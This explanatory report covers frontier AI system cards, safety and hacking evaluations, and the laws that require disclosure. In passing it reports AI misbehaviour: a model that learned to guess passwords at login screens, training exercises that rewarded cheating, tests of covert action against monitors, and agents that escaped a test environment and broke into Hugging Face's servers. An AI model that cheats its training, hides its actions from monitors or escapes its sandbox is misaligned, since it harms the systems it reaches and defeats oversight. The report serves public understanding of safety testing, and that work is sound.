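# Public safety testing reports for frontier AI models: what they contain, how hacking and misuse tests are run, and whether disclosure builds trust

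## What is a safety testing report, and what does it contain?

A system card is a report that an AI company publishes when it releases a new model. The report covers what the model can do, which dangers the company tested for, what protections it added and why it judged the release acceptable. The fullest examples come from the makers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. The company writes the card, runs most of the tests and sets the standard the model must meet, though outside organisations usually supply some of the evidence. A recent example is the 212-page *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the American developer Anthropic published on September 1, 2026.

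The name for these reports varies a little. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, uses "model card" and "system card" for the same document. A launch announcement is a separate, much shorter document. When Anthropic announced an earlier pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, it included one chart of misbehaviour in testing and referred readers to the system card for the rest.

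Before a release, a developer starts with a safety framework, a standing policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tracks and how it will respond when a model reaches them. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A framework defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. To compare a new model against these thresholds, testers use benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and looser methods such as red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the system as an adversary would.

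A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers prompted it badly or gave it too little time. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and computing time to bring out everything the model can do. Anthropic acknowledges that in scientific work this remains difficult and error-prone, even for expert researchers who know language models well. Refusals make it harder, since a model that declines to discuss pathogens will do badly on a test about them even if it could answer the questions. Developers therefore make a helpful-only model, a test version without the usual trained refusals. Anthropic used one for several of its biological tests and found that even this version sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks.

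Safeguards are measures against misuse, such as training the model to refuse, restricting who gets access, and using classifiers, which are automatic filters that flag or block dangerous requests or answers. For hacking, Fable 5.1 has two filters in sequence. The first screens all traffic based on the model's internal activity. The second, a separate language model, examines whatever the first has flagged and helps decide whether to block the conversation. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. A developer has to measure the model's dangerous abilities with the safeguards off, and then measure how hard those abilities are to reach with the safeguards on.

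### From two pages to three hundred

Safety testing reports grew out of *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. It proposed that a machine-learning model should come with a one- to two-page record of its intended uses, its training and test data, and its accuracy for different groups of people. One example covered a program that detects smiles in photographs and gave its error rates by age and gender. OpenAI used the name "system card" for its reports on the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and the language model GPT-4 in 2023. The word "system" fits because the public uses a model together with its filters, usage rules and monitoring, and the danger depends on all of them.

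In 2024, the safety results in a card could still fit into a few pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, has a seven-page contents list. Bike4Mind's archive page, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, gives the card's full length as 319 pages. The September card is a third shorter. Both cards have the same seven main parts, and their contents lists show how long each part is.

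| Part | Question | Pages, June 2026 | Pages, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | Could the model contribute to a catastrophe? | 42 | 31 |
| Cyber | Can it find and exploit software flaws, and do the blocks on that ability hold? | 12 | 14 |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | How does it answer people who ask for something harmful, or who are at risk themselves? | 18 | 18 |
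| Agentic safety | When it acts with tools, will it do malicious jobs, and can an outsider hijack it? | 11 | 13 |
| Alignment | Does it deceive, cheat or evade supervision? | 119 | 49 |
| Model welfare | If it has interests that matter morally, how is it faring? | 34 | 27 |
| Capabilities | How good is it at useful work? | 56 | 40 |

The alignment part accounts for 70 of the 107 pages that disappeared. But length is a poor guide to how much testing took place. Developers drop some tests from a card because they have reached saturation, which is when models score so high that the scores no longer distinguish them. Anthropic retired a hacking benchmark in September for that reason.

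Model cards now cover at length how a model behaves, but they include less than they once did about how the company made it, which was their original subject. Anthropic's September card describes its training data and process in less than a page, mostly covering general types of sources and how its web crawler operates. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI about the June models, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

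### The parts of a card

The policy evaluations come first. In the September card, they cover chemical and biological weapons and two dangers that Anthropic groups under "autonomy": a misaligned system with wide access to sensitive assets, and research automation fast enough to upset international security. The evidence comes partly from automated tests and partly from specialists, who work with the model on dangerous scenarios and then rate how much it helped on a fixed scale. These ratings measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. For research automation, Anthropic relies on the experience of its own staff.

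The cyber part is more like an ordinary exam. The model gets a piece of software in a closed environment and has to find or exploit a flaw, and in most of the tests a program checks whether it succeeded. This makes the scores hard to dispute, but what they imply about attacks on real, defended networks is much more debatable. The rest of the part covers how much harmful traffic the classifiers catch, how much legitimate security work they block by mistake, and how well they withstand people paid to get past them.

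The section on safeguards and harmlessness covers how the model behaves in conversation. Anthropic gives the model requests in seven languages across 16 areas of its usage policy, then reports how often it handled harmful requests safely and how often it wrongly refused harmless ones. Both rates are needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests. For longer exchanges, the company's policy experts write a persona with objectives and tactics, another Claude model plays that user, and the score depends on the whole conversation. Other tests cover suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, child safety, political even-handedness and elections. The grading is deliberately strict, and many of the answers about illegal drugs that actively discouraged drug use still failed because they went on to give procedural detail.

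An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running code or operating a browser. The agentic part of the report covers tests of whether the model will carry out malicious jobs and whether it falls for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page that the agent will read while working for someone else. Training the model to refuse harmful requests offers little defence against prompt injection, because the user is the victim rather than the attacker.

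The alignment part covers the model's own conduct, whoever is using it. Anthropic draws on tens of thousands of generated test conversations, monitoring of its employees' use of the model, analysis of the model's internal activity and a review of its training. The training review found that some exercises had inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing passwords at login screens, and that the model carried the habit over to exercises without that flaw. After an audit, Anthropic judged that around half of its computer-use exercises either encouraged cheating or left openings for it, and removed them from future training until it could improve them. This part also includes an experimental review by an earlier model, Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave a near-final draft and access to many internal messages. The review described the draft as accurate but listed several omissions.

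Newcomers are least likely to expect the section on model welfare. Anthropic writes that it is deeply uncertain whether its models have experiences or interests that matter morally, and that it would be a mistake to assert confidently that they do not. The evidence comes largely from interviews, in which an interviewer model put 41 questions to Mythos 5.1, about 25 times each, on subjects such as memory, monitoring and retirement from service. Anthropic also had the model choose between being more helpful and receiving some benefit for itself, and looked for expressions of distress in training and use. The transcripts show why self-reports are weak evidence, since 93.9% of responses included the caveat that the model might be answering positively only because of its training.

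The capabilities section, the most familiar part, compares the model's benchmark scores in software, science, law and medicine with those of rival models. Figures for rivals generally come from their developers or from public leaderboards, so the test conditions are not always equal. Anthropic also flags possible contamination, the presence of test material in training data, for a set of mathematics problems taken from papers from June 2026, the month the model's training data ends. These comparisons are partly advertising, but they also bear on safety. Anthropic acknowledges that its biological tests may miss the danger from general improvements that make all biological research more productive.

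### One model, two names

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds, but different safeguards. Fable is the public version, and its classifiers block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. At release, this applied to the life sciences, with cybersecurity access to follow.

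When a classifier flags a hacking request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. A hacking test of Fable 5.1 would therefore mostly measure Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran those tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off, and gives no separate hacking scores for Fable because it says they would nearly match the older model's. Substitution also affects other results. In one test of prompt injection against coding agents, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response, and all the successful attacks were against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 with its substitutes also scores as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answer some requests that Mythos would have refused.

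A score is close to meaningless unless the report states which configuration was tested. Testing the bare model helps show what a trusted customer, a thief who stole the weights, or an attacker who had beaten the safeguards could do with it, while testing the protected product helps show what an ordinary user will encounter. Even a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation, can change the results. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt and 94% of the time with the one Anthropic uses in its consumer app.

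Anthropic promises to state throughout which configuration it tested, and mostly does, but the labels need careful reading. In the cyber section, "Mythos 5.1" means the model with its safeguards off. In the harmlessness section, "Mythos 5.1" and "Fable 5.1" are usually interchangeable. Where they differ, "Fable 5.1" means the model with the consumer app's system prompt, still without the production classifiers. There is also an earlier, helpful-only version. A summary of the policy evaluations lists the final version of Mythos 5.1 as the model tested, but according to the methods pages that follow, several of the biological scores come from the helpful-only version. Anthropic considers the two versions close enough for its conclusions to hold, though it admits that the difference modestly lowers its confidence.

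### From a score to a release

In a card, the developer sets out a threshold and the evidence, judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, and uses that judgement to decide on safeguards and release. No formula connects these steps. Assessments of whether a model can automate AI research show how much depends on the developer's judgement.

Anthropic treats that threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. It defines such an acceleration as a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. Anthropic used to rely on automated research tasks, but it did not run them for Mythos 5.1 because recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them. One replacement is CoBench, an internal test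 in which the model must diagnose a real fault that engineers solved, using a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. The company also tracks an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 was above the long-run trend line by about the same margin as its recent predecessors, which Anthropic interpreted as no further acceleration. The independent evaluator METR thought the model probably could not automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

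The factor that Anthropic calls most significant is that its staff had used the model every day before release, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. That is reasonable evidence, perhaps better than any benchmark, but outsiders cannot check it. They also cannot check many of the company's measures of its own research speed, which it keeps confidential. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, but it expressed less confidence in its latest overall assessment of this risk than in earlier ones.

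A score in a high-risk range can also be inconclusive. Anthropic had the helpful-only version run simulated political influence campaigns, and it scored 28.5 and 29.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, within the range the company associates with its upper tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had saturated and the targets were simulated users, while the tier's definition depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model or change their beliefs. Both reasons are fair, but a saturated test also cannot show that a model falls short of a threshold, so the question remains open for a model already on sale. Anthropic notes that the version it released refused to do these tasks.

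For known chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had passed the threshold, because it finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model has. The threshold is significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic therefore applies several safeguards: real-time classifiers, control over who is exempt from them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, plans for a rapid response to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. The threshold for new kinds of weapon is higher, as the model would have to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic judged that it could not, mainly because experts who worked with it found few original ideas and poor strategic judgement, but still kept the previous model's wider biological safeguards. In cybersecurity,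 too, Anthropic placed the model in the lower of two risk tiers but still added blocks.

A model can cross a threshold and still be released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity under its own framework. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model broadly. In practice, a threshold mainly serves to require more safeguards, and the card's argument then depends on whether those safeguards are good enough.

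### System cards and risk reports

A system card covers one release. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, regularly but not with every model, that assess the danger from all of its current models taken together. Each one explains how the models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the protections relate to one another. The August 2026 report covers models and company actions up to July 15. It also discusses two models that Anthropic has no plans to release publicly, which could otherwise go unnoticed because system cards come with releases.

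The two kinds of document depend on each other. The risk report sets out the full argument as numbered claims, and the next system card records what the new model changes, so a reader needs the report to understand the changes. One claim in the August report is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Mythos 5.1 was the first model to beat Mythos Preview on the company's tests of covert ability, with roughly twice its rate on one of them. Anthropic decided that this did not significantly weaken the claim, partly because it had since started using a stronger model for monitoring.

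Ratings can also change between cards. In June, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "very low". The August risk report raised it to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests came to light, and the September card kept that rating. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had raised the rating because it was less certain.

### How OpenAI and Google arrange their reports

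OpenAI published the Astra card as a web page two days after Anthropic's card. It begins with a log of changes, followed by a safety overview of seven numbered points, starting with the Critical rating. The same points appear in OpenAI's *Safety overview*, a shorter page for readers who will not open the card. They include bad news as well as good; the fifth is that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

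The Astra card has a chapter on OpenAI's own use of the model before any test results. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even inside the company for a model with Astra's level of hacking ability. The chapter describes encrypted copies of the model, an initial period of restricted use, and monitoring that alerts staff who can halt a job. Anthropic covers internal use in the alignment part of its report, mainly as a source of evidence. The next chapters of the Astra card cover harmful requests, users under 18, and jailbreaks.

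OpenAI's tests also used different configurations, although there is no pair of names like Fable and Mythos. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests and its jailbreak tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, and describes the jailbreak results as a measure of one layer of protection. It ran the tests for under-18s with the age protections in place. The main set of harmful requests draws on cases that earlier models had handled badly, so its error rates do not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

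The Astra card also kept growing. By September 29 the log had six entries, including corrections and new appendices that extended the card to two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and to a line of always-on agents called dots.

Google has kept the older name, "model card", and, at least until recently, more of the older format. *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, from 2025, covers how the company filtered its training data and what hardware it used, much as the 2019 proposal intended. In October 2026, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which describes, among other things, a mistake in one of the company's training runs.

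## Who publishes these reports, and who has to?

At first, companies published safety reports because they had promised to. Each company decided what its promise covered, and no regulator was responsible for checking that it was kept. In July 2023, seven American companies, including Google and OpenAI, agreed with the White House to publish a report on every significant new model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to be open about how they did this, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive details.

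### Three disputes in 2025

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. It called the release experimental. Google published a six-page card on April 16, after three weeks of public use, and a fuller version later that month. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them.

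OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, and said it would not write a system card because the model was not a frontier model. In May it launched a web page of safety scores for its models, including GPT-4.1.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on July 9 with no card at all. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly, which is unusual between competitors. xAI had also missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework. It published both the framework and a Grok 4 card in late August, about six weeks after the model.

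All three companies eventually published some safety results, so public pressure had some effect. But it worked only after release, when the information was less useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model. The voluntary promises also let Google decide what counted as a release and OpenAI decide what counted as a frontier model.

### California's law

California was the first American state to require these reports. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect in January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

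The law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Any later training by the developer counts towards the total. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers.

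These definitions would have settled much of the argument in 2025. The report must come out before the model or at the same time, so publishing a model card six weeks late breaks the law. A model counts as deployed once third parties can use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so a company could hardly avoid the requirement by calling a widely available model experimental. Whether a model is at the frontier depends on the computing power used to train it, not the company's opinion. GPT-4.1 might still have been exempt, but this is unclear because OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used.

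When releasing a model, every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps the company took to follow its safety framework. A system card that includes all this satisfies the law.

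The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The developer's model must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Much of a 212-page Anthropic system card is therefore voluntary. Anthropic would not have to report on conversations about self-harm or on model welfare, and it could publish far shorter summaries of the dangers the law does cover.

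Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law lists ten subjects the framework must address, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, protection of the model's weights and risks from the company's internal use of the model, but it does not set the thresholds. A company can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

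Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

A separate rule prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the rule also covers statements about whether they are following their framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The rule applies even to what a company publishes voluntarily, including its announcements.

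Other information goes only to the state. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents listed in the law involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a damaging hack that hurts nobody may not qualify. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Both kinds of report are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report on incidents using only anonymised and aggregated information.

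Breaking these rules can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue to collect it. Each fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue a developer must have to count as "large." SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations. These protections may matter more than the fines, because outsiders rarely know which tests a company skipped.

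### Who checks?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Because companies hold much of the expertise, they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have powers to verify it. Singer and colleagues see the law as a way to collect evidence for later policy, and they want California to build its capacity for evaluation.

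*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the law gives the state no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators responded to objections to an earlier draft by dropping its requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raising its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

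The first public accusation over OpenAI's Astra models fits ARI's prediction. In September 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of not publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. If that is right, OpenAI may have broken state law. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, whereas the same failure under the Seoul commitments would have brought only criticism.

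The state's own case against OpenAI arose from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16.

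California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. The alleged conduct closely resembles what SB 53 prohibits, but the title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. One possible reason is that those laws offer stronger remedies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he describes as risky. SB 53 provides only for fines when a company breaks its publishing rules.

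OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since published detailed technical and independent reports. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even a state with subpoena power is having trouble getting more than the public already has.

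### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's definitions and its rules on release reports, redactions and false statements.

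Where the laws differ, New York's is mostly stricter. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe it has. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million each. California asks a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject in its framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's wording could make a vague framework harder to defend.

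New York also sets up a permanent oversight office inside its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a statement with the office naming their main owners and contacts, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can write further rules, including new publication requirements, without waiting for legislators. Registration is already open, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and on November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit.

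### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds companies either way. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

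Under the code, the fullest report goes to a regulator. Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory prepares a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model, the company's reasons for releasing it, its risk assessments and safeguards, and the role of outside evaluators. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can use these to judge whether a test measured what the company thinks it did, which is hard to do from a score alone. A company acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version on time.

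The public is entitled to much less. Signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards. California's publication rule has no necessity condition, so Europeans may learn more about a model from a card written to satisfy Californian law than from anything the code requires. The EU's penalties are stronger, though. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

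### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison. Its summer edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, using their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. The two areas most relevant to safety reports are risk assessment, which covers the quality of a company's tests and the role of outsiders, and information sharing, which covers what the company discloses.

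| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The top three companies do better at sharing information than at assessing risk, which suggests that publishing a report is easier than testing well. Mistral ranks last even though it signed both the Seoul commitments and the whole EU code, so signing is weak evidence of good practice.

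The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and this affects what it scores. Its ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's own survey, whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and how it has engaged with proposed safety regulation. A company could publish excellent test reports and still lose marks on all three. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey, and they hold the top five places overall. The reviewers work outside the institute, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

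In its index, the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their red lines. The California and New York laws are weak on this point because they hold a large developer to its own framework but let it replace a demanding promise with an easier one.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, chosen to include models of different types and sizes, and marked each of 11 subjects as detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but safety-critical subjects often appeared in fewer than half of them, according to the paper.

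Their own figures support a weaker contrast. Interpretability, meaning explanations of how a model reaches its outputs, appeared in about 20% of cards. Safety evaluation appeared in about 65%, and bias and unintended uses each appeared in about 60%. The larger problem was that many cards mentioned safety without giving details. Hugging Face hosts many kinds of models, including many small ones, so these percentages are weak evidence about the system cards of frontier developers.

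Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 models, including some from the frontier companies, with an automated system. It searched for public documents, and three language models voted on how fully the documents covered each of 23 topics. Safety evaluation and critical risks together made up 45% of the score. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. The largest gaps were in deceptive behaviour, false statements and child safety. xAI's high score contrasts with its D- for risk assessment in the institute's index, but the two studies examined different periods and measured different things. Under the automated system, a company can score well by describing a test in detail, even if an expert would think the test was poor.

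### When anyone can change the model

Some developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI could correct and extend its Astra card because it controls the model that customers use. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't control the copies people have downloaded.

A user who trains the downloaded model further can, deliberately or by accident, stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The refusal rates in the original card then no longer apply. The weights also come without the classifiers and monitoring that run on the developer's servers. The person who changed the model may copy the old card, write a new one with little detail or publish nothing, and other people may then build on that version.

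*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all the models had a card, and 75.2% had safety fields. But many of these contained only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, and did not describe how the model was tested or what conditions made its safety training fail. Popular models did not have fuller safety documentation than less popular ones, so user demand does not seem to improve the cards.

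Chae and colleagues also found that cards rarely disclose a model's ancestry in any standard way. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, and the new model can pick up the older one's style of refusal or its flaws. Someone who downloads the new model cannot tell where its safety behaviour came from, or which earlier cards to consult. The researchers propose a standard safety card that would list a model's ancestors, the source of its safety training and how it behaved in tests. Alongside the card, they propose licences that restrict harmful uses, because only 21.2% of the models had an acceptable use policy and the most common open-source licences do not accommodate one.

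A better card would help people who want to use a model responsibly, but the original developer would still have no practical way to track what others did with the model. The American laws do little about this because they apply to those who train models with enormous amounts of computing power. They probably don't cover someone who makes a small change to a downloaded model, even if that change removes the safeguards described in the original card.

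## How do developers test whether a model can hack?

Most hacking depends on a flaw, a mistake in software that lets an outsider make it do something its makers never intended. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. Once maintainers learn of a flaw, they write a patch, and many flaws then go into a public catalogue. A zero-day is a flaw the maintainers do not yet know about, so no patch exists and even people who install every update are vulnerable to it.

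Developers test hacking skills in stages. The easiest tests are puzzles with a hidden answer. Harder ones ask the model to find flaws in real code or turn a known flaw into a working exploit. The hardest tests have the model work alone for many hours on current, well-defended software, where nobody knows in advance whether there is a usable flaw. Testers usually run all these tests with the model's safeguards off.

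### Why developers retired the easier tests

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a format that comes from security competitions, the organiser hides a secret string in a deliberately weak system. The contestant proves success by retrieving the string, so nobody has to judge the answer. A good score shows that a model knows the standard techniques and can apply them without help. It shows less about how well the model would attack real software, because the organiser planted the weakness and made sure someone could find it.

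OpenAI used an internal set of these challenges to decide whether a model had reached High, the level below Critical in its framework. It also used CVE-Bench, a test built on known flaws in web applications. Models now score so well on both tests that OpenAI stopped using them before it tested GPT-6 Astra.

Saturation can mislead readers well before every model reaches 100%. When people first compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, scores on many of the benchmarks they used were already close to the maximum. The research group Epoch AI points out that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but that this was hard to see from those scores. The gap became visible on newer benchmarks that still had room for higher scores.

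The next stage up uses real code. CyberGym, the hacking benchmark that Anthropic retired in September, tests whether a model can write an input that triggers a known flaw. SEC-bench Pro, which OpenAI still uses, tests whether a model can find flaws. It contains 183 confirmed flaws in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. These engines run the code that web pages send to a visitor's computer, so a flaw in one can let a hostile page attack its visitors.

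Discovery is hard to grade because an input that crashes the engine might trigger the intended flaw or a different one. OpenAI found that the benchmark's public grader could not reliably distinguish between the two. This limited scores regardless of the models' ability, so when scores on a test like this level off, the cause may be the grader rather than the models. OpenAI added a second AI agent, which reviews the model's work and checks whether repairing the faulty files makes the problem go away.

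Finding a flaw is useful to both attackers and defenders, since a maintainer can patch it. But an attacker who can crash a program is still far from controlling it. Browsers and operating systems have layers of defence to prevent that, and getting through them takes a different kind of work from finding the flaw, so the newer tests concentrate on exploits.

### What OpenAI means by Critical

A model reaches Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework, if it can either (1) find unknown (zero-day) flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention, or (2) devise a new attack strategy and carry it out from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a broad goal.

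Neither condition contains a number, so someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how strong a defence has to be. A benchmark score can't answer either question. In July 2026, OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading cyber model before Astra, at High. Sol could find flaws and pieces of exploits, but it could not complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself.

OpenAI tested Astra with automated benchmarks and long trials that its own experts supervised. The table lists the three public benchmarks for which OpenAI published scores for both models. Some of the scores appeared in the card and others in the launch announcement.

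| Benchmark | Material | What earns credit | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8 | Each of 16 steps towards full control | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws in many kinds of software | A complete exploit of the intended flaw | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled programs | All six objectives, within four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |

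The percentages measure such different things that the columns say little about which test is hardest.

### How ExploitBench turns attempts into a score

For each flaw in ExploitBench, the model receives the flawed source code, the history of changes up to the fix, a short description of the bug, the patch, and both the flawed and the repaired program. It also gets the usual developers' tools, but not a working example of an attack. So the test measures whether a model can turn a fully documented flaw into an exploit. This is roughly the position of an attacker who reads a new patch and hopes to attack before people install it.

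The benchmark divides the path to a full exploit into 16 steps, grouped into five tiers that run from reaching the faulty code, through causing a crash and gaining partial control, to running any code the attacker likes. A program checks each step. OpenAI gave its models five attempts at each flaw and counted every step that at least one attempt reached. If any attempt ran arbitrary code, the model earned full credit for that flaw. The final score is the average over the 41 flaws.

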